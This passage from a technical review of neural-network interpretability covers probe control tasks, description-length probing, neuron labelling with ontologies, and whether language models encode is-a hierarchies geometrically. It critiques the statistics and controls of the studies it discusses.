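These rules show that the mapping networks are accurate enough to recover the definitions, but not whether the image networks combine "war train" and "empty train" to reach "type A". A network that labels 99% of trains correctly will agree with the correct definition about 99% of the time, however it works inside. Testing for this combination requires changing the activations. *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2025) proposes a method for doing so.

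### Control tasks

A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the network organises its activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. The probes were trained on vectors from ELMo, an early language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on its context. The real task was to read each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be a verb in every sentence. Nothing links the words that share a random tag, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

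The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The difference is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 percentage points for a nonlinear probe with one layer of 1,000 units, and 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points for a linear probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
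| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

The large nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the probe to 10 units helped a great deal, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

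Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can memorise more easily from the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

The same problem arises with an ontology of animals. If the same species appear in both the training and the test photographs, a probe for "mammal" can memorise the label for each species without finding anything that mammals have in common. A control ontology would call a random half of the species "mammals". If the probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points. The tester can also keep some species out of training. Memorised labels don't help with those species, so accuracy on the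 random labels should fall to chance, while a real common property of mammals should still help with the real labels.

Low selectivity does not prove that the concept is absent. Control tasks are based on the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its method reads out parts of speech by prompting the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word the model is reading, and a random tag is a function of that word, so some of the control score may come from the network.

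### Description length

Two probes can have the same accuracy even if one learned a rule from fifty examples and the other needed fifty thousand to memorize a list. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to compress them. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when the probe is guessing between two labels (p = 0.5), and about 0.15 bits when p = 0.9.

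The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on it and use that probe for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. The total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Hᵢ₊₁),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and Yᵢ₊₁ and Hᵢ₊₁ are the labels and activations of the next block. If the activations are organised by the concept, the probe learns quickly and the later blocks are cheap. If it has to memorise, it keeps paying for words it has not met.

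Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment, including on ELMo's bottom layer, whose vectors ignore context. On that layer, a nonlinear probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, a selectivity of −2.6, presumably because the real tag of a word such as "love" depends on the sentence, while its random tag never does. Description length ordered the tasks more sensibly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order or was otherwise misleading in eight cases, while description length gave the right result in all ten.

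They also compared ELMo with an untrained version, which kept the trained word vectors at the bottom but had random weights everywhere above them. Probes still read parts of speech from the first layer above the word vectors with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. On its own, the 95.7% could be mistaken for evidence of learned grammar. Description length differed more, at 294 kilobits for the untrained network and 192 for the trained one. It was also longer for the untrained network in nearly all of their comparisons across seven language tasks.

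An untrained network scores well because random weights still pass on much of the input, and a probe can learn the concepts from that. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report no such baseline for the trains, so we do not know how much of each score is due to training. They did train new image networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures. When labelled examples were scarce, the mapping networks were usually more accurate, even though the researchers had 22 designs to choose from for the image networks and only two for the mapping networks. The concepts were therefore easier to learn from the trained networks' activations than from the pixels. An untrained network's activations might also have made them somewhat easier to learn.

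### Why more information is not the point

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection to probing. If probing is meant to measure the information I(Z; h) that activations h carry about a property Z, then the best probe is the most accurate one, because it gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues see no informational difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the property. On this view, Hewitt and Liang are wrong to penalise memorisation, and preferring simple probes makes the estimate worse.

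But a perfect estimate would tell us nothing about the network. The network computes h from the input x, and processing can lose information but cannot create it, so

I(Z; x) ≥ I(Z; h).

If the network also gives every input a different h, it loses no information and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, which would mean that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would then measure how much information English sentences carry about their grammar, which doesn't depend on BERT.

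The word "dolphin" determines that the animal is a mammal, so any network that represents each word differently, even one with random weights, has all the information about "mammal" that the word provides. A photograph of a dolphin contains what a viewer needs to recognise it, so in this sense the pixels encode "mammal" too. The claim that a network encodes category membership is therefore interesting only if we limit the probe that reads it out, for example by restricting its size or the number of labelled examples it gets.

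Pimentel and colleagues try to make the measure more useful by subtracting a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their probes left 0.23 bits of it unexplained using BERT and 0.39 using fastText, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, and the error arises because the probes have limited training data. They conclude that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction instead, and cite Voita and Titov's work on how readily a probe can learn. Description length seems to be a reasonable way to measure this, although it still depends on which family of probes the tester chooses.

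### Linear or nonlinear probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that they find information in a form the network could easily use. A unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, just as a linear probe does, so if a linear probe can detect "mammal", a single unit could in principle detect it too. Linear probes are also less able than more complex probes to memorise arbitrary labels, as the control tasks show.

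De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hold that linear combinations of activations are in general not enough to read an ontology's concepts, because these concepts can combine others in complicated ways. Take the concept of a train that carries passengers or freight, but not both. Suppose that activation a is 1 if the train carries passengers and 0 otherwise, and that activation b is 1 if it carries freight and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes ua + vb + c and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. It must output "yes" for passengers alone and for freight alone, so u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. It must output "no" for an empty train and for a train with both, so c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no linear probe can read this concept from a and b, though a small nonlinear probe can.

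The example also shows that a nonlinear probe can score perfectly on a concept the network has no state for, in this case "passengers or freight, but not both". The probe reads two simpler concepts and combines them itself, and its score would be the same if the network had already combined them. A linear probe's failure is ambiguous too, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and could use a concept that no linear probe can find. Pimentel and colleagues add that the number of layers is a poor measure of a probe's complexity, since one hidden layer can represent any reasonable function if it is wide enough.

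It therefore makes sense to train both linear and nonlinear probes and compare their scores. If a linear probe reads a concept as well as a nonlinear one and has much higher selectivity, there is little reason to prefer the nonlinear probe. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the tester needs further evidence that the network, and not the probe, combines the information.

### Probe scores and behaviour

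Even a selective linear probe may find something that has little to do with what the network does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for grammar in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of probe that reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. It measured behaviour with a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule of English, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

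Models with better probe scores did not do significantly better on the benchmark. Even the most predictive of the three probes explained only about 5% of the variation between models. When the researchers looked at 13 areas of grammar separately, two of the probes were significantly related to performance in one area, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. But another probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning rather than grammar, also predicted scores in one area, irregular word forms. A single correlation of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a grammatical representation causes the behaviour.

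They also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult sets of pairs, whether the probe had found the link that the choice depends on, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 40% to 60% of cases.

Small differences in probe score between models may not matter, because every model might use its representation of grammar and have a good enough one. The mismatch on individual sentences is harder to explain, because the probe and the model handle the same sentence. Still, Agarwal and colleagues did not edit the activations, and their probes may have missed the form in which the models represent grammar. The experiment therefore shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for a behavioural test, but leaves open whether the models use what the probes read. Tan and colleagues found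 a mismatch between probes and answers for plant names, which suggests that the same gap exists for ontologies.

### Recent practice

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The claim about low selectivity is safer than the claim about high selectivity. Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but not one that reads "furry" in place of "mammal". Such a probe would fail on random labels and succeed on most real ones, so its selectivity would be high.

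For this reason, some newer controls test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when it is copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can do using position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

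In the animal example, a tester who suspects that a probe relies on habitat could similarly shuffle the "mammal" labels among sea animals and, separately, among land animals. The proportion of mammals in each habitat would stay the same, so a probe that relied on habitat would be just as accurate on the shuffled labels. If a probe trained on the real labels did much better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would have to be using something that separates dolphins from sharks.

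*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), for example, also still uses description length. Agarwal and colleagues recommend targeted tests of the model's output as the gold standard for behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) pairs each reading of a broader concept with an attempt to change it. The readings matched the true broader concepts far better than shuffled ones, but in some models the directions used for these readings only weakly affected the output.

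## Naming individual neurons with classes from an ontology

Researchers can start with a single neuron and search for the ontology class that best describes what activates it, whereas probing starts with a concept and searches for it in the activations. A mapping network may combine thousands of activations, so its success doesn't show whether the original network has a single neuron for the concept. If one neuron responded to mammals and nothing else, the original network itself would distinguish mammals from other inputs. Choosing the right class for a neuron is difficult because a large ontology contains many candidates.

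### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this kind of labelling for image networks, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe the method in more detail. Each unit they studied produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in a picture. The researchers assembled pictures with 1,197 labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and the like, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared this region with the region of each label:

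IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region.

If a unit's active region covers 100 squares, dogs cover 200, and they overlap on 60, the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/240, or 0.25. A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring label if the score exceeded the low threshold of 0.04.

They also replaced the units with random rotations of them, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. Far fewer of the new units matched a label, so training seems to align concepts with individual units to some extent. But a rotation loses no information, and a classifier can do just as well with the rotated units. A failed search for a "mammal" neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

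The labels formed a flat list with no is-a links between them. Zhou and colleagues excluded 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for "car". A unit that responded to a broad class missing from the list would have scored badly.

### Concept induction

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, replaced the flat list with a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. Their group, led by Pascal Hitzler at Kansas State University, uses concept induction, a technique that searches for a description separating two sets of examples. Its inputs are a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and an ontology K. Ideally, it returns a class expression E such that

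- K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and
- K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

In words, the ontology implies that every positive example falls under E and does not imply this for any negative example. When no expression separates the sets perfectly, the program returns the best approximations it finds.

The fullest account is the group's journal paper. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, trained an image network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "bedroom", "street" and "skyscraper". It reached 86.5% accuracy on validation images. They then studied the 64 neurons of a late layer, one at a time, in four steps:

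1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. Those that activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum became P, and those that activated it to at most 20% became N.
2. People had already listed the objects in each photograph. The researchers linked each object to the Wikipedia class with exactly the same name.
3. A program called ECII searched the hierarchy for expressions that separated P from N. The researchers kept the best one as the neuron's label. Some labels join two classes, such as "footboard ⊓ chain", which here means a picture containing both.
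4. They searched Google Images for the label and ran the new pictures through the network.

The is-a links let the program propose a broader class than any the annotators wrote down. If sofas, stools and armchairs all activated a neuron, the program could propose "seat". But most labels were specific objects such as "soap dispenser", so the hierarchy seems to have contributed little.

### How many labels held up

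Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. The other 50 received labels, and the researchers counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new pictures of the labeled class activated the neuron. Twenty of the 50 labels (40%) passed. "Activated" appears to mean any value above zero, because a later table gives the same percentages under that heading.

The researchers had set aside a fifth of the new pictures for a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether those of the label rank higher than the rest. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the usual 5% level. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but we can work one out from its z-scores. With n₁ pictures of the label and n₂ others, the chance that a random picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random other picture is roughly

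½ + |z| √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)),

if we ignore ties. A neuron indifferent to its label would score 50%. The results run from 56% to 92%, and the table shows five of them.

| Label | Label's pictures that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it | Mean activation (label / other) | Chance of ranking higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower stall and cistern | 100% | 54% | 5.26 / 1.35 | 92% |
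| Crosswalk | 91% | 29% | 4.17 / 0.67 | 89% |
| Central reservation | 98% | 85% | 7.43 / 3.71 | 78% |
| Slope | 91% | 69% | 1.59 / 1.37 | 60% |
| Building | 81% | 73% | 2.08 / 1.81 | 56% |

The label "building" failed the test and "slope" passed, but knowing that a picture shows a slope helps little in predicting how strongly the neuron will respond.

In *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure with another network and set of photographs. They confirmed 32 of 64 labels, and 29 of these passed the rank test. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, they took labels from WordNet instead and tested them on sentences written by GPT-4. Of 53 labels, 31 passed the first check, 25 of these passed it again on new sentences, and 23 passed the rank test.

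### Two million candidates

A search this large will nearly always find some label that fits. Suppose ten pictures activate a neuron, ten do not, and each class applies to any given picture with probability one half. A given class then has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of separating the two sets perfectly. With two million independent classes, we should expect about two perfect labels for a neuron that responds at random. The real search is narrower because only classes linked to the annotated objects can fit, but pairs of classes add many more candidates.

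The program's own score does little to expose bad labels. Coverage is the share of examples that a label sorts correctly:

coverage(E) = (positives that E covers + negatives that E excludes) ÷ all examples.

If a neuron has 10 positive pictures and 990 negative ones, a label that fits none of them has a coverage of 0.99. All 50 labels in the journal paper had a coverage of at least 0.96. One neuron's label, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new pictures that fit the label activated the neuron.

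Testing the labels on new pictures addresses this problem well. Those pictures played no part in choosing the labels, so an accidental fit would recur only by chance. Of the 50 labels, 30 failed the test, which suggests that the worry was justified.

The 80% rule would be weak on its own, since it ignores how often other pictures activate the neuron. The "central reservation" neuron responds to 85% of other pictures and would probably have passed the rule with many other labels. The rank test takes those other pictures into account. Bergamin, who reviewed the journal paper, asked whether so many tests call for a statistical correction. A correction would make little difference. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 20 tests would remove "slope" and "footboard and chain" and leave 17 labels.

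### Several labels for one neuron

A confirmed label can still be wrong. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose labels from the same lists of objects, without an ontology. For the neuron that concept induction had labelled "night table", GPT-4 proposed "bedroom". Both labels passed both checks, but the neuron's mean activation was 4.7 for pictures of bedrooms and 2.5 for pictures of night tables. "Bedroom" is one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise, so the neuron may well track bedrooms and respond to night tables because bedrooms often contain them. In the second set of photographs, six neurons received the confirmed label "snowy mountain", which was also one of that network's ten outputs.

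To separate such rival labels, a tester needs pictures that fit only one of them, such as night tables in a shop. In a related check, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used neuron labels to find concepts that two image networks wrongly relied on to recognise an ox. The networks' "ox" scores for generated pictures of these concepts were harder to tell apart from their scores for real pictures of oxen, especially when a picture combined several concepts.

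Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to largely unrelated things. In the journal paper, one neuron activated for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 91% of hedge pictures. Confirming the label "skyscraper" does not rule out "hedge", because confirmation only requires the neuron to respond more, on average, to pictures with that label than to the other pictures. Those other pictures may include few hedges or none.

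The group responds by giving each label an error margin, the share of pictures not showing the concept that still activate the neuron above some threshold. For "buffet", 12.4% of other pictures activated the neuron to more than 20% of its maximum. The researchers conclude that at most about 12.4% of buffet detections are mistakes. This does not follow, because it ignores how rare buffets are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects 40 of them. It will also respond to about 118 of the other 950, so roughly three quarters of its detections will be wrong. The margin for "buffet" also rose to 25.8% on a different set of photographs, although most margins at that threshold fell.

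### One concept across many neurons

Conversely, a network can encode a concept without having a single neuron for it. The neuron labelled "fire hydrant" activated for only 6% of new pictures of fire hydrants, but a linear probe using all 64 neurons could tell whether a picture showed a fire hydrant with 92.5% accuracy. The probe may have relied on streets instead of hydrants, but the layer still contained information that separated the pictures, which the search through single neurons missed. A failed confirmation is therefore evidence against a neuron's label, but it doesn't show whether the layer as a whole encodes the concept.

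Dalal, Rayan and colleagues partly address this by combining neurons with related labels. One "skyscraper" neuron activated for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. Requiring four neurons to activate together reduced these figures to 81% and 13%. The researchers could find these four easily because their labels were related, but they could not check all 2⁶⁴ groups that 64 neurons can form. Their method would therefore miss a concept spread over neurons with unrelated labels. Sparse autoencoders, which express activations using a larger set of learned features, are a newer way to look for such concepts.

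d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, avoids the choice of neurons by looking at whole layers. A self-organising map is a grid of cells, here 15 by 15, each holding a vector as long as the layer's own. During training, the cell most similar to each activation vector moves closer to it, and so, to a lesser extent, do its neighbours. Similar activations therefore end up in nearby cells. D'Aquin then compares where the examples of one concept land with where the whole dataset lands.

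He tried four measures of how well a layer represents a concept. They were how concentrated the concept's examples are, how well the best single cell picks them out, the cosine distance between the two maps, and relative entropy,

D = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the share of the concept's examples in cell i and Qᵢ is the share of all examples there. His test network read painters' biographies and predicted whether a major museum held their work. He assumed that a good measure should rise towards the output for the two classes the network was predicting, and should do so similarly for both. Only relative entropy did, ranging from 0.039 to 0.52. By this measure, the last layer represented "painters from Florence" comparatively well, while "painters from Antwerp" stood out in the first layer, perhaps because their biographies use different words.

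However, comparing scores between concepts of different sizes is risky. Some of d'Aquin's categories had as few as 30 painters, who can occupy at most 30 of the 225 cells. If the whole dataset were spread evenly over the grid, 30 painters chosen at random would score about log(225/30), or 2.0 with natural logarithms, which is well above the score of either predicted class. A tester should therefore compare each concept with random groups of the same size.

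### Using the ontology's links

The methods described so far test membership in single classes. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu make more use of the is-a relation. They linked 672 object labels from the Network Dissection images to WordNet and marked each broader class wherever one of its subclasses appeared. A region marked "cat" or "dog" also counts as "animal", even if nobody gave it that label. This gave them 1,177 concepts to match against units.

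Massidda and Bacciu also replaced IoU with recall, the share of a concept's area in which the unit is active. IoU penalises a unit for responding to anything outside a concept, so a polysemantic unit scores badly on all its concepts. For one unit, the best match was "house" by IoU and "bandstand" by recall. Recall can reveal several concepts in one unit, but a high score does not mean that the unit is specific to any of them.

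Next, they grouped units from successive layers whose concepts were close in WordNet. One group had 27 units and six clothing concepts, including "shirt" and "sweater". Disabling it lowered the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points on clothing stores and 5 on dressing rooms, but accuracy fell little on most unrelated scenes. This is better evidence of use than a label alone. As a control, the researchers disabled only the units for "jersey", which lowered accuracy less. This was to be expected, because these were only some of the 27 units. Disabling 27 units with unrelated labels would have been a fairer comparison.

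WordNet supplied the link between "shirt" and "clothing", so these groups do not show that the network links them. Massidda and Bacciu came closer to testing this by adapting Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. For six animal concepts, they measured how often a step along one concept's direction increased a later layer's response to another concept, rather than the network's output. A step towards "vertebrate" increased the response to "placental mammal" at about 87% of the positions showing placental mammals, where 50% would mean no overall effect. When they shuffled the concepts, the average effect disappeared.

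This shows that directions for related concepts influence each other, but the labels may be partly responsible. Every region marked "placental mammal" is also marked "vertebrate", so the two detectors were trained on many of the same pixels, and their directions would probably have been similar even if the network represented the concepts as unrelated. The influence was also positive both ways between "animal" and "placental mammal", whereas an is-a link holds only one way.

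## Is-a relations as geometry in language models

A network can encode both "mammal" and "animal" without encoding that mammals are animals. Language models represent concepts as vectors, so researchers can look for is-a relations in the distances and angles between them. Several groups have compared these measurements with WordNet's is-a hierarchy and found a good fit. However, some of this fit would also appear with a made-up hierarchy, and researchers mainly disagree about how much.

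### Distances in a tree

In the animal example, dolphin and shark are three is-a links apart, because the path between them goes from dolphin to mammal to animal to shark. Bird and shark are two links apart. Vectors can reproduce these link counts exactly. If "animal" is at the origin and each is-a link is a step of length 1 in its own direction, perpendicular to every other step, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two concepts is the number of links between them.

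Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, searched the language model BERT for such an arrangement, using a kind of probe that Hewitt and Manning had designed for the grammar of sentences. The probe multiplies each activation vector h by a matrix B, and training adjusts B so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j.

A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether "dolphin" or "mammal" is the broader concept. A second probe therefore fits ‖Bhᵢ‖² to the depth of word i below the top of the hierarchy. On new sentences, the predicted and true values had rank correlations of 0.82 for distance and 0.89 for depth. For randomly generated trees, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.21, even on the training sentences.

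This control is weaker than it looks. A noun has the same position in WordNet in every sentence, so a probe can memorise the positions of common words and reuse them in the test. The random trees seem to have changed with each sentence, in which case memorising words would not have helped the probe predict them. A stricter control would shuffle the words over WordNet's tree once and use that arrangement for every sentence, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag.

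Some researchers look for trees in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of concepts in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth, so a large tree fits into few dimensions. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) used a 64-dimensional hyperbolic probe for grammar rather than is-a links. For taxonomies, hyperbolic space may add little. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) audited image-and-caption models built to use hyperbolic space. Their geometry was still almost flat after training, and adding vector length to vector angle did not detectably improve predictions of distances in a concept tree.

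*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) checks for a tree among the words of a prompt without training a probe. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. For dolphin, mammal, bird and shark, the sums are 3, 5 and 5. But points that are all equally far apart also pass this test, and unrelated vectors of similar length in a space with many dimensions are nearly equally far apart. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a tree without a comparison with random vectors.

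In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) read the direction of is-a links from embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. Their probe turns each embedding into 128 numbers, and they train it on known is-a pairs so that none of the parent's numbers exceeds the child's. A program then builds the hierarchy that breaks this rule least. They trained the probe on Wikipedia's categories and applied it unchanged to 61 subject categories of scientific papers, where it scored 0.931 on a measure of overall structure (1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the probe learned something more general than a list of pairs. However, the tree shape and transitivity of the result come from the method, because the program would return a tree for any set of vectors and "no greater than" is a transitive relation. Kim and Joe say they are not making a diagnostic claim about the embeddings.

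*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models use such a structure. Removing the dimensions that encode depth and distance harmed performance on artificial tasks about moving through a tree. However, these trees were specific to the tasks and were not taxonomies of concepts.

### Concepts as vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what geometry an is-a hierarchy ought to have before looking for it. They study the last step of a language model. The model has by then turned the text so far into a vector λ, and it scores each possible next word-piece y by comparing λ with a stored vector γ(y), the unembedding vector:

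P(y | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y)).

Unembedding vectors are weights, not activations, so they are the same for every input. This makes them a reasonable place to look for general rules such as "every mammal is an animal".

The angles between these vectors are partly arbitrary. If we double every γ(y) along one direction and halve λ along the same direction, all the probabilities stay the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore need a principle for choosing the scale of each direction. They want concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of the output and the sex of the person it refers to, to be perpendicular, and they approximate this by "whitening" the vectors:

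g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors vary around it. After whitening, they vary equally in every direction.

Next comes the vector for a concept. Adding the vector ℓ_animal to λ should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. The addition changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

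ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)),

so this quantity must be zero. In other words, "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal, and so must every other animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then fix the length of ℓ_animal so that its dot product with an animal word is ‖ℓ_animal‖².

The same reasoning gives the prediction about hierarchy. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals and is neutral about everything else. Making the next word more likely to be an animal should not affect whether that animal is a mammal, so the two vectors should be perpendicular:

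ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it. The vector for "dolphin" is the vector for "mammal" plus another part, perpendicular to the previous one, so the steps down a branch resemble those in the ideal tree above.

This equation also follows from a shorter argument. Every mammal is an animal, so every mammal word has the dot product ‖ℓ_animal‖² with the animal vector. If ℓ_mammal is an average of mammal word vectors, it has the same dot product, and subtracting ‖ℓ_animal‖² leaves zero. The argument requires only that mammal words are a subset of animal words and have the same dot product with the animal vector as animal words in general, so it would hold even if "mammal" were not a meaningful category.

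### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, a small Google model whose unembedding vectors have 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet concept, they collected every word that falls under it, so "dog" was included under both "mammal" and "animal". They kept concepts with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the concept's words have similar scores that differ from those of other words.

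As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. The word lists stay the same, so the mammals are still a subset of the animals, but a word's vector is no longer related to its meaning. The table gives the results for nouns. The results were similar for verbs and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

| Test | Prediction | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words on their concept's vector, divided by its squared length | 1 | near 1 | near 0 |
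| Cosine between the parent and "child minus parent", using all words | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate random 70% of the words for each concept | 0 | near 0 | about −0.2 |

They also checked the effect on the model's output. Adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so the odds for a single pair of words often changed by a factor of about three in either direction. They had also fitted the vectors to the same words they used in this check. The check shows that the geometry has roughly the intended effect at the last step, but not that the earlier layers use a hierarchy to reach the model's answer.

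### Would any hierarchy do?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same geometry also appears where there is no hierarchy. They repeated the analysis with emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, with nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and with random unembedding vectors in place of the trained ones. They found similar orthogonality each time, and attribute it to whitening in a high-dimensional space.

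They explain the problem with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f. If the space has at least six dimensions, whitening can make the six token vectors perpendicular to one another, and we can give each a length of 1. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only a. Taking each category's vector as the mean of its tokens gives

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a.

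Then

ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 3/9 = 1/3,

so ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0. The predicted relation holds exactly, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c instead of the mean. With a sum, this relation fails, because 1 − 3 = −2, but their point stands.)

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 word-pieces, so their vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but they can be nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.022 for n = 2,048. Most pairs of unrelated directions will therefore have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. Finding that two concepts are nearly orthogonal is only interesting if there was some reason to expect otherwise.

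The same applies to another result from Park and colleagues, that sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simple shape. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random categories form one too.

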